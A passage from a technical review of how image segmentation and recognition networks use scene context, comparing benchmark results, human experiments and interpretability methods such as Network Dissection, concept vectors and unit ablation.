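Traces of editing may also have affected the results. The generator was instructed to leave the object's pixels exactly as they were, but the reviewers checked this by eye and could easily have missed a slight change of light or texture. Running the generator on each photograph without changing the scene would have shown how much the editing alone matters.

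Training may help the weaker models. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) reports that a text-prompted detector performed better after training on objects placed in generated backgrounds.

### Replacing the object and keeping the scene

A model can also go wrong in the reverse situation, when the surroundings stay the same and the object changes. Li, Juvekar and colleagues built the HalluSegBench benchmark to test this (*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, 2025). It first appeared in June 2025 and has since grown to 3,673 pairs of pictures covering 816 kinds of object. In each pair, the second picture is a copy of the first in which GPT-4o has replaced one object with something similar, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi. The team set aside 1,739 pairs for testing and used the rest for training.

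They ask the model for both objects in both pictures. It should outline the bus in the original and the taxi in the copy, and return nothing for the other two requests. To measure how badly it fails on those two, let $M$ be the region of the object that is really there, $C$ the part of the model's outline that falls on that object, and $N$ the part that falls elsewhere. The confusion mask score is

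$$\text{CMS} = \frac{3|C| + |N|}{3|M|}$$

where the bars count pixels. Suppose the taxi covers 1,000 pixels and the model, asked for the bus, outlines 600 of them plus 150 pixels of street. The score is (1,800 + 150)/3,000, or 0.65. Returning nothing scores 0, and outlining exactly the wrong object scores 1.

The models tested combine a segmentation network with a language model, so they can also take requests such as "something that can fly". SAM 3 was not tested. The table gives scores for the simpler requests, which refer to the object directly.

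| Model | Original picture, asked for the replacement | Edited picture, asked for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The average across all models and both kinds of request is 0.40 for the original pictures and 0.62 for the edited ones. Li and colleagues conclude that models rely on which objects are likely in a scene. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence because they chose replacements that suit the scene. A taxi is as likely as a bus on a city street, so the street can't explain why models confuse the two more often in one direction.

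Other differences between the two requests might explain the gap. For example, one phrase in the benchmark is "front zebra", which still partly fits after the zebra is replaced with a cow, because the cow is also in front. Editing may also leave traces in the picture that make the new object harder to recognise. The benchmark's other measure is the IoU for the correct request minus the overlap between the outline for the wrong request and the object actually there. It averages 0.42 when the phrase changes and 0.40 when the picture changes, so the gap nearly disappears.

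The errors are real and large, whatever causes them. When asked to segment an object that was no longer in the image, LISA-7B had an error score of 0.99 for small objects and 0.60 for large ones. Small objects are harder to identify, but the score also exaggerates the difference because it divides by the object's area, so a stray patch of a given size counts for more when the object is small.

RobustSeg is Li and colleagues' model, which they trained on all four kinds of request. On the original pictures, its score was just over half that of SESAME, an earlier model trained to refuse requests for absent objects, but on the edited pictures it was only slightly lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.43. Even a model trained on pictures like these often outlines the replacement object when asked for the original.

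### From airplane to cloud

CAFE's third group keeps the scene and the object's shape but changes what the object is made of. SAM 3 did far worse here. It accepted 66.3% of the misleading phrases, such as "real airplane" for the cloud, and its presence-recognition score was −0.241. By the same calculation as before, it accepted about 42% of the valid phrases. In 37.8% of the pictures, it outlined the object for the misleading phrase but failed to outline it properly for the valid one.

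Liang and colleagues then had GPT-5.5, a language model that can read images, operate SAM 3. GPT-5.5 has ten turns in which to send SAM 3 a phrase, zoom in on the returned outlines, try another phrase, and finally accept an outline or report that the thing isn't there. As before, the figures for valid phrases are calculated.

| Edit | Misleading accepted, SAM 3 alone | Misleading accepted, with GPT-5.5 | Valid accepted, SAM 3 alone | Valid accepted, with GPT-5.5 |
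|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 10.3% | 8.1% | 88% | 99% |
| Surroundings | 7.9% | 12.0% | 94% | 99% |
| Material | 66.3% | 29.2% | 42% | 91% |

The checker more than halved the errors on changed materials. However, its instructions include a warning that objects in the pictures may have altered materials, and an explanation that a marble statue shaped like a person is a sculpture and not a person. CAFE marks answers by the same rule. Some of the improvement may come from being told this rule, and the paper doesn't test the checker without it.

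With changed surroundings, adding the checker made SAM 3 accept each of the two phrases more often. False acceptances rose from about 47 pictures to 71. The instructions probably explain this too. They tell GPT-5.5 to try a more general phrase if the first one finds nothing, and to outline a related object if the request is slightly inaccurate. If GPT-5.5 can't find a polar bear, it might well outline a bear instead. Nearly half of the increase came from outlines that weren't on the edited object, which is what we would expect if GPT-5.5 kept searching after the first phrase failed.

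Two examples in the paper show the checker's strengths and limits. On its own, SAM 3 accepted the prompt "ECG monitor" for a desktop computer in what looks like a hospital room. The checker, GPT-5.5, identified the screen as an ordinary computer, tried "patient monitor", which returned nothing, and correctly reported no match. But it also accepted "toy tiger" for a toy bird with tiger stripes, even after zooming in.

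Carion and colleagues had already tried a simpler kind of checking on ordinary photographs. They trained a language model, Llama 3.2, on human judgements and used its answer about whether the requested object was present in place of SAM 3's. The presence-recognition score rose from 0.82 to 0.86. This checker couldn't rephrase the request to fit a similar object.

### Is an airplane-shaped cloud an airplane?

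The 66.3% counts as an error rate only if the reviewers' answers are right. CAFE's rules exclude an edit if people would still use the old name with a material in front of it. They therefore exclude an ice table, which is still a table, but include a bronze statue of a bicycle because nobody can ride it. Other collections are less strict. For example, LVIS, a large set of labelled photographs, allows the same object to be labelled a toy, a deer and a toy deer.

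Liang and colleagues knew this, so they used "real airplane" as the misleading phrase rather than "airplane". The answer then depends on the word "real", to which SAM 3 may give little weight. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that the model's decision depends heavily on wording. In one set of photographs, it accepted "glass" in 93% and "see-through object" in 1%. In another set, showing camouflaged animals, it accepted "camouflaged object" in only 2%, even though part of the network had roughly located the animals. When the researchers fixed the presence score at 1, the average IoU rose from 0.010 to 0.469. They found nearly the same acceptance rates in Meta's *SAM 3.1*, a later version that changes how the model tracks several objects in video.

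In all 18 pairs of phrases that Wu and colleagues compared, SAM 3 accepted the plain noun more often than the descriptive phrase. That would fit a model that mostly responds to "airplane" in "real airplane". SAM 3 may also have rejected some valid phrases, such as "amethyst crystal" for a dove made of crystal, because of their wording. The paper doesn't include results for the plain word "airplane" or a score for people who hadn't learned CAFE's rules, either of which would help to separate the two problems.

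The comparison between the groups is also flawed. When the surroundings change, only they match the misleading phrase, while the object's shape and surface match the valid one. When the material changes, the background stays the same, so the airplane-shaped cloud may still be at an airport. Shape and surroundings then both match "airplane", and only the material matches "cloud". SAM 3 could be favouring whichever phrase matches more of these cues.

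Shape is still the more likely explanation, because surroundings alone rarely misled SAM 3, and surface markings alone didn't often mislead it either. Putting the same cloud airplane in a scene where nobody would expect an airplane would test this directly. If SAM 3 still accepted "real airplane" about two-thirds of the time, the airport would not be the cause.

If shape is the answer, SAM 3's concept of an airplane covers airplane-shaped things in almost any place and more or less any material. People also use a concept like this when they call a carved horse a horse, but they can switch to a stricter one when someone asks for a real horse, which SAM 3 mostly doesn't do. Freiesleben treats having a concept as a matter of degree, and by that standard SAM 3 has a partial concept of an airplane. It lacks the distinction between a thing and a likeness of it, which has little to do with relying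 on context.

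## People and models shown the same altered scenes

People use context too, so relying on it doesn't necessarily make a network unlike them. To find out where they differ, researchers have to show people and networks the same altered pictures and compare their answers.

### When people need the surroundings

Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011), in *Exploring Tiny Images*, asked 11 people to name outlined regions of photographs, choosing from 21 categories. In pictures at full size, people were right 96% of the time from the region alone, and seeing the rest of the picture added two points. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 32 pixels on the longer side, accuracy was 66% from the region alone, 67% from its surroundings alone, and 89% from both. (The blanked region kept its outline, so the 67% is a little generous.)

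A program did the same task using the look of each region and counts of which categories appear together, where, and at what size. Context raised its accuracy by three points on full-size pictures and by 13 points on tiny ones, where people gained 23. One reason the program gained less than people did is that it often failed to recognise neighbouring objects. It identified only 30% of boats by their appearance in the tiny pictures, so boats were little help in identifying the water around them.

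Context can make up for blur when people try to recognise an object. In Daskagianni and Barenholtz (2021), *The contribution of different contextual informational sources in visual object recognition*, people saw an object with or without its scene and raised the object's resolution until they could name it. The effect of context depended on whether they knew the place and on properties such as how well the object fitted the scene. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects stood in their proper spatial relations.

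Evidence for the effect is more mixed than these results suggest. Markov and Võ (2025) report in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* that later researchers struggled to replicate early experiments in which people chose between given answers, but that experiments in which people named the object did show the effect. Markov and Võ asked people to report an object's state, such as how far open a laptop was, after a brief look. In pooled data from 116 participants, people made more errors with unfitting scenes than with a neutral blend of two scenes, but fitting scenes didn't reduce errors compared with the blend. The type of scene explained only about 0.2% of the variation in errors.

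### Objects seen for a fifth of a second

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten online experiments, each with 80 people, using 2,259 COCO photographs covering 55 categories. A box marked where the object would appear. The picture then stayed on screen for a fifth of a second in most experiments, and the participant typed one word. They compared people with DeepLab (a semantic segmentation network), the detector YOLO3, and their own network, CATNet, which processes a crop of the object and the full picture in separate streams. CATNet learned only from unaltered photographs.

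The smallest objects were about one degree of visual angle across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. People named 14% of them from a tight crop and about 66%, or 4.7 times as many, with the whole picture. For objects eight times as wide, they named 67% from the crop and only 1.1 times as many with the whole picture. CATNet named 2.5 times as many of the smallest objects with the whole picture as from the crop, and 1.05 times as many of the larger ones. Context helped people and CATNet most with small objects, as it did the backbones in the 2026 masking test, but it helped people more than CATNet.

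DeepLab, a segmentation network of that period, did almost as well as CATNet on large objects but did not benefit from context as strongly as people did in the cases where people needed it most. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's general trouble with small objects, which would also make it hard for the network to recognise small neighbours.

Further experiments altered the surroundings but not the object. Moderate blur did not lower accuracy for people or CATNet, while heavy blur removed the benefit of context. Cutting the picture into a 4-by-4 grid and shuffling the pieces around the object lowered people's accuracy but not CATNet's, which fell only with an 8-by-8 grid. People therefore seem to depend more on a scene's layout than CATNet does.

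The researchers also replaced the surroundings with a texture that had similar low-level statistics but no recognisable objects. People then did slightly worse than with the crop alone, while CATNet did slightly better on the smallest objects. Such textures do carry some information. In *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, Lauer, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) found that people could categorise scenes from similar textures better than from colour alone.

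### A background gap for people

Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects into other photographs, some from the object's own class and some from a different class. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested more networks on these pictures, including CRTNet, a successor to CATNet. Faster R-CNN is a detector, and DenseNet is a classifier that received only the crop. The table averages the results over four object sizes. The last column is the background gap, which is own-class minus other-class accuracy, as for ImageNet-9.

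| | Original photograph | Crop only | Own-class background | Other-class background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.6% | 47.1% | 51.0% | 31.5% | 19.5 |
| CRTNet | 78.3% | 58.4% | 75.1% | 42.3% | 32.8 |
| CATNet | 61.3% | 35.5% | 56.5% | 21.7% | 34.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 51.5% | 32.8% | 38.9% | 30.0% | 8.9 |
| DenseNet | 50.1% | 50.2% | 45.5% | 42.5% | 3.0 |

People also have a substantial gap, smaller than those of the two networks designed to use context but larger than the detector's. They did about 16 points worse with a misleading background than with no background.

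Just pasting an object onto another background of its own class lowered people's scores by 21.6 points and CRTNet's by 3.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong relative sizes and unnatural edges may be responsible. If people give less weight to surroundings that look wrong, their gap in real scenes could be larger than 19.5 points.

These figures are based on a brief glance, and people would probably do much better with a longer look. People could also type any word, while the networks chose from 55 categories. Bomatter and colleagues think a completely fair comparison is almost impossible because people have decades of visual experience. They trust the pattern across conditions more than the absolute scores.

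### Floating mugs and giant mugs

A pasted object can be in the wrong place, at the wrong size and without support at once. Bomatter and colleagues separated these problems by generating 15,773 images of household scenes with a 3D engine. They put objects in their usual places, lifted them 25 centimetres into the air, moved them somewhere unlikely (such as a microwave in a bathroom), or enlarged them two to four times. In other images, they both lifted the object and moved it somewhere unlikely, or hid everything around it.

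All of these violations lowered people's accuracy. Even enlarged objects were harder to name than normal-sized ones, although larger objects are usually easier to name. Small objects that were both floating and out of place were much harder to name than the same objects with no surroundings. CRTNet was less accurate than people overall, but its accuracy fell in the same conditions.

CRTNet makes one prediction from the object alone, $y_t$, and another from the object and its context together, $y_{t,c}$. It combines them as

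$$y = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{t,c}$$

where $p$ is the network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how reliable the first prediction is. A clear object therefore gets little influence from its surroundings, much as in the calculation with the clearly paved sidewalk.

Across six conditions and two object sizes, CRTNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, 0.66 for DenseNet and 0.36 for CATNet. A version of CRTNet that answered from the object alone also reached 0.89, so the correlation is not good evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do. That version had no context to use, so its correlation must come from something else, probably that small objects are harder for both people and models. CATNet's result is another reason for caution, because its correlations with people had been between 0.87 and 0.95 in seven of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

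### Which object changes the description

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and produce text, allow another comparison. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, erased one object at a time, as in the 2019 test, and measured how much descriptions of the scene changed. They call the change counterfactual semantic saliency. For an object $o$, it is

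$$\text{CSS}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(d_j),\, E(d'_k)\big)$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_N$ are descriptions of the original picture and $d'_1, \dots, d'_N$ are descriptions of the edited one. $E$ is a language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The object with the highest score is the one whose removal changes the descriptions most.

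The study used 307 photographs, with three to six removable objects in each, and 1,306 edited copies. It collected 16,603 usable descriptions from 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene. People and models had the same instruction to guess in one sentence what was happening and leave out objects that didn't help explain it. The 19 models included versions of GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, and each described every picture five times.

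Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, and the models agreed with people in 57% to 65%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the models closed two-thirds to five-sixths of the gap between guessing and human agreement. The 73% may be slightly too high a standard, because both groups' scores used the same ten or so descriptions of each original picture.

The models' scores depended more than people's scores did on an object's size, its closeness to the centre, and its low-level salience (how strongly it stands out in brightness, colour or orientation). They depended less on whether the object was a person. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because models mention people less often or describe people who are not in the picture.

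Of the four differences, only excess dependence on size was clearly related to how well a model matched people. Models with a larger excess agreed with people less often (correlation −0.61). Many of the 19 models come from the same few families, so this is weaker evidence than 19 independent models would give.

When a fishing rod was erased from one scene, people described a pile of trash instead of fishing equipment. People's descriptions marked the rod as the most important object, but none of the 19 models ranked it first. The picture also contained a much larger white bird. Models could often infer the fishing from what remained, and some described the rod as if it were still there. In such cases, an object can score low because the model relies heavily on context, just as context led the 2019 classifier to give a high keyboard score to a desk with no keyboard.

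### Repeating the edits with a second model

The 2019 removal test relied on a single inpainting network. Wen and colleagues used Google's Nano Banana 2 for their main test, then repeated all 1,306 edits with MAT, an older inpainting model of a different type. The gap between models and people remained for all 19 models, as did the four differences in what their scores depended on.

This is good evidence that the models' results don't depend on the quirks of one image editor. It is weaker evidence of the size of the gap, because people described only the Nano Banana 2 pictures. In the repeat, the models described different edits from the ones people had described, which could itself lower the agreement between them.

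Erasing an object with an editor can also change other parts of the picture. Wen and colleagues found that these changes were only weakly related to object size. The changes affected people's and models' scores to a similar degree, so they don't explain why the models depended more on size than people did. The models still depended more on size when a different language model compared the descriptions, although fewer models then differed from people in their dependence on low-level salience.

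Disagreement among people explains only part of the gap. In the quarter of scenes where people's choice was least stable, models matched it about as often (34%) as another group of people did (29%). In the most stable quarter, models matched it 92% of the time and people 100%. The gap was widest in the second most stable quarter, at 74% for models and 99% for people. These comparisons exaggerate the gap in the stable scenes, because the researchers used the same people's descriptions to sort the scenes and to calculate human agreement.

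*Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (Wen, Skaza and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, describes two problems with erasing one object at a time. First, objects can stand in for one another, as with the three parked cars, so removing only the cake from a birthday party may leave the description unchanged. Second, removing a table may leave bottles floating in the air, and a description that mentions this makes the table look more important than it was. The researchers suggest removing related objects together.

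Descriptions also reveal only so much about recognition. A model may recognise the fishing rod and still write much the same sentence as it would if the rod were removed. The study shows that people and models differ in which objects affect their descriptions of a scene, but not whether they need one object to identify another.

### What would count as human-like

How much a network relies on context is a poor test of whether it resembles people, because people's own reliance varies with object size. Seeing the whole picture raised their accuracy 4.7-fold for the smallest objects and hardly at all for the largest. Some networks depend on backgrounds more than people do and others less, and a network could match people's average reliance while using entirely different cues.

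The kind of cue is more informative, but cues have to be tested one at a time. The jigsaw test revealed a difference between people and CATNet that overall correlations did not show. By this standard, using cars to identify a road is fairly human.

The conditions under which people and models rely on context may matter most. Any good predictor should use context more when an object is small or blurred, so finding this pattern in both is only weak evidence that they are similar. A model's failure to ignore context when the object is clear is stronger evidence of a difference. In scenes generated by Gairola and colleagues, unlikely nearby objects barely affected people but often misled a classifier built on DINOv3. Training with pasted objects nearly closed this gap, so the gap was not a fixed property of the network.

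Shetty and colleagues did not test people on their edited streets, so there is no human comparison for roads and sidewalks. A fair test would show people and networks the same streets with and without cars, at several levels of blur. If removing the cars made people mislabel the pavement only when it was blurred, but made the network mislabel it even when it was sharp, the network would be relying on cars in a way that people don't.

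## Matching parts of a network to named concepts

Most of the experiments so far altered a picture and recorded how the output changed. To find out whether anything inside a network corresponds to a sidewalk, researchers check when parts of the network are active and what changes when those parts are removed, as in Freiesleben's two tests.

### How Network Dissection names a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated every unit as if it were a tiny segmentation network. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer. It applies the same filter everywhere, so its output is a coarse map of activity across the picture. The method has five steps:

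1. Collect pictures in which people have outlined many concepts. The researchers merged five collections into one, called Broden, which has more than 60,000 pictures and 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.
2. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activity at each location.
3. Find the level that only the strongest 0.5% of this activity exceeds, and mark the areas above it.
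4. Compare the marked areas with the outlines of each concept.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

The comparison adds up areas over all the pictures before dividing:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the area that unit $k$ marks in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area that people outlined as concept $c$.

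To check the names, the researchers showed people the pictures that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which had been trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the counts by type. The table covers only the units people could describe in words.

| Type of concept | Layer 1 (96 units) | Layer 2 (256) | Layer 3 (384) | Layer 4 (384) | Layer 5 (256) |
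|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All types | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Raters accepted the automatic name | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Raters accepted a person's description | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

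Objects are the largest group from the third layer on, although the network was trained without object labels. The automatic names are fairly good for the last layer and poor for the first. Deeper networks matched more concepts. ResNet matched the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes matched more than those trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no units that matched colours, so the training task seems to influence which concepts appear.

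Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the exercise with VGG-16, trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 of the 1,825 concepts tried: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. This time the outlines came from a UPerNet segmentation network, the design that Shetty and colleagues had found to be sensitive to missing cars. Its mean IoU was only 23.4% for objects, so some of the mismatch between units and outlines may come from errors in the outlines.

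In the 2017 work, two AlexNet units matched "road" early in training. One later became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. Cars and airplanes both stand on pavement, so the units may have detected the context first and the object later. Similar appearance could also explain the change, since units that changed their concept during later retraining often moved to one with similar colours or textures.

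### What an overlap of 4% is worth

Freiesleben objects that the threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Even the best units in their examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30. He adds that in ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of the units pass the threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

The scores are low partly because of the method. A unit's marked areas cover 0.5% of all locations. If walls cover 10% of locations, a unit active only on walls would score only 0.05. Areas marked at random would score at most about 0.005 for any concept. A score of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times the score expected by chance, though the marked areas still outline the concept very poorly.

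Zhou and colleagues list other reasons for low scores. A unit may respond to something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and so overlap little with the label "chair". It may respond to something Broden has no label for, such as the corner of a room. Several units may also represent a concept together, which the method can't detect.

A unit can also be better at detecting an object than at outlining it. In VGG-16, the airplane unit had an IoU of only 9.0%. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which the network had never seen, by checking whether its peak activity passed a fixed level. This separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That is impressive for one unit out of 512, but far from a concept of an airplane. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes. If the unit were right 85.6% of the time on both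 kinds of picture, it would raise about 144 false alarms in 1,000 pictures containing two airplanes. The test also didn't swap backgrounds, so it can't show whether the unit was responding to the airplane or to the sky or runway around it.

Each unit is compared with about 1,200 concepts, so some could also get their names by chance. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. This is a rotation, which later layers can undo exactly, so the network's accuracy stays the same. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the names reflect real properties of individual units. However, a network can do about as well without units that people can name. When the researchers retrained the later layers on the mixtures, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for the original units.

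### Concepts spread over many units

If several units share a concept, a method has to look at them together. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, kept the marked areas from Network Dissection but gave each unit a weight. The combined outline of a concept is

$$M(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[A_k(x) > T_k\right]\right)$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the activity of unit $k$ at a location and $T_k$ is its threshold. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the activity passes the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Fong and Vedaldi learned a separate set of weights for each of 682 concepts and tested them on new pictures.

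Combining units improved performance over the best single unit two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them, which suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts across more units. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts when outlining them, and for 88.1% when deciding whether a picture contained them. Most of the exceptions were concepts with very few training pictures or very small objects. Outlining worked best with about 16 units for objects, eight for parts and materials, and 128 for colours.

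Units also matched more than one concept. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer was active on the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, and about 15% of the units in the first layer were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. In many pictures of dogs, the activation of the best dog unit didn't overlap the dog at all. Earlier researchers had often illustrated a unit with the pictures that activate it most, which hides such failures.

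Each concept's weights form a list of numbers, so Fong and Vedaldi could compare concepts by cosine similarity. The results depended on how they had learned the weights. The concepts most similar to "dog" were cat and horse when the weights were learned from outlines, but muzzle and paw when they were learned from whole pictures. With whole pictures, the concepts most similar to "wheel" included headlight, car and road, and those most similar to "street" were sidewalk, streetlight and licence plate. Weights learned from whole pictures evidently reflect whatever usually appears with a concept, so a detector built this way may partly detect context.

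Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked whether a concept affects the output. The user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the activity of one layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$. If $h$ is the network's zebra score as a function of the layer's activity $f(x)$, then the sensitivity of that score to stripes is

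$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

A positive value means that a slight push towards stripes raises the zebra score. The concept's final score is the fraction of zebra pictures with a positive value. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only the concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5.

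In two standard classifiers, stripes mattered for recognizing zebras, red for fire engines, and huskies for dogsleds. Huskies are context, since they pull the sled but aren't part of it. The measure counts how often a concept raises the score but not by how much, so a concept that raised every score only slightly would still get the maximum of 1.0.

The vector may also represent something other than what its name suggests. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. Freiesleben similarly notes that if basketballs are the only orange things in the example pictures, a basketball vector may represent orange. A sidewalk vector learned from ordinary street photographs could likewise partly represent parked cars. Freiesleben nevertheless counts the method as evidence that networks learn some human concepts, but not as evidence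 that single units store them.

### Switching units off

Ablation tests whether a network uses a concept, which neither overlap nor a good combination of weights can prove. Researchers set a unit's output to zero and measure how much the network's performance drops. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this with AlexNet in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, and Bau and colleagues (2020) did it with VGG-16. Both networks had learned to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

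| Network | Units switched off | Effect on the class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | One unit active on beds | Youth hostel down 23 points, bedroom down 15 |
| AlexNet | One unit active on waterfalls | Waterfall down 50 points, the largest drop |
| AlexNet | The 5 most important for a class | Down about 28 points on average |
| AlexNet | The 10 most important for a class | Down more than 40 points on average |
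| VGG-16 | The 4 most important for ski resort | From 81.4% to 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | The 20 most important for ski resort | From 81.4% to 53.5% |
| VGG-16 | The 20 most important for each class | Down to 53.0% on average |
| VGG-16 | All 492 others | Down 3.6 points on average |

(The VGG-16 figures come from telling one class from all the others, with chance at 50%. The AlexNet figures are the ordinary share of each class's pictures that the network labels correctly.)

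Switching off the bed unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, and switching off the 20 ski resort units lowered it only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so damage to a few of them barely changes it.

Freiesleben puts the average drop in accuracy for a class at around 8% and finds a drop of that size unconvincing. The average depends heavily on which classes and units it includes. Zhou and colleagues report that for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, switching off the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst-hit of 365 classes is bound to show a large drop, but they also switched off random mixtures of units as a control, and this lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than switching off individual units did.

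He also predicts that removing every airplane unit in ResNet (up to 37, by his count) would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. This doesn't follow from the small effect of removing one unit. Units can stand in for one another, like the three parked cars in the occlusion example, so removing them together may do far more harm. Something like this happened in AlexNet and VGG-16, where removing a handful of units moderately damaged the network's ability to recognize a class and removing 20 nearly destroyed it.

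But researchers picked the groups of units in these experiments by the damage that removing them caused, not by their names, so the experiments aren't quite the test he asked for. They show that each class depends on a small part of the layer, but not whether that part represents anything with a name. Other evidence shows that you can tell a good deal about a unit's function from its concepts. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's overlap with every concept, which class would be harmed most by removing it. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

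The best test of units matched to a named concept comes from a network that generates pictures of churches. In 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked its units by their overlap with trees and switched off the top 20. The area of trees in the generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed and the network filled in walls that the trees had hidden. These units pass both of Freiesleben's tests to a fair degree, although nearly half of the tree area remained. Freiesleben calls an earlier version of this work a strong step in the right direction.

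The researchers also switched on 20 door units. This added doors to buildings, most easily where there was already a window, but hardly ever to trees or the sky. So even when a network has units for doors, whether a door appears can still depend on the surroundings.

None of these studies ablated units in a segmentation network. An obvious experiment would be to switch off the units that match "car" and measure how the sidewalk labels change. If the labels got worse even in photographs without cars, the units would be doing something besides detecting cars. If the labels got worse only in photographs with cars, the experiment would trace the effect that Shetty and colleagues found to those units.

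### One unit for each concept?

According to Freiesleben, Olah and colleagues (2020) are perhaps the strongest defenders of the view that single units hold concepts. They used activation maximisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit is as active as possible. From many such pictures, they concluded that units hold separate concepts and that the arithmetic connecting the units amounts to reasoning with those concepts. They also argued that certain tasks require the same concepts in any network.

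Freiesleben replies that the generated picture changes with the starting noise and the settings, and that people tend to see the concepts they are looking for. Some units produce several unrelated things, such as cat heads and car fronts. The pictures also don't show how a unit affects the output. Ablation largely meets this last objection for the units researchers have tested, but it doesn't show that each unit has only one concept.

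Experiments with training methods also count against that claim. Freiesleben cites work by Leavitt and Morcos in which penalising units for responding to particular classes could even improve a network's performance. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half the units of a layer during training, far fewer of its units matched named concepts, but accuracy fell by only two points. Apparently, single-unit concepts are a by-product of some kinds of training, and recognition does not require them.

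The defenders have a stronger case for groups of units than for single units. If 37 units match "airplane", no single one is the network's concept of an airplane, but the whole group might be. In 2017, Bau and colleagues expected networks to spread some concepts over several units, and they measured single units to find out how far networks separate concepts into individual units. In these older convolutional networks, small groups of units seem to represent many concepts that people would recognise, though the groups overlap a lot.

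### Forcing a segmentation network through named concepts

Researchers can also build concepts into a network instead of searching for them. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) did this for street-scene segmentation in *Semantic Bottlenecks*. They inserted a narrow layer with 70 channels into a trained network, so everything the later layers receive passes through it. Each channel had its own named concept. Eleven were materials, such as brick and glass, and 59 were parts, such as a car's wheel or a person's arm.

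The researchers trained the 70 channels on pictures in which people had outlined these concepts. They then retrained all the later layers on Cityscapes. The table gives the mean IoU for PSPNet (the pyramid network of Zhao and colleagues) and the newer MS-OCRNet.

| Position of the bottleneck | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Early | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Middle | 77.4% | 77.8% |
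| Late | 74.7% | 77.3% |

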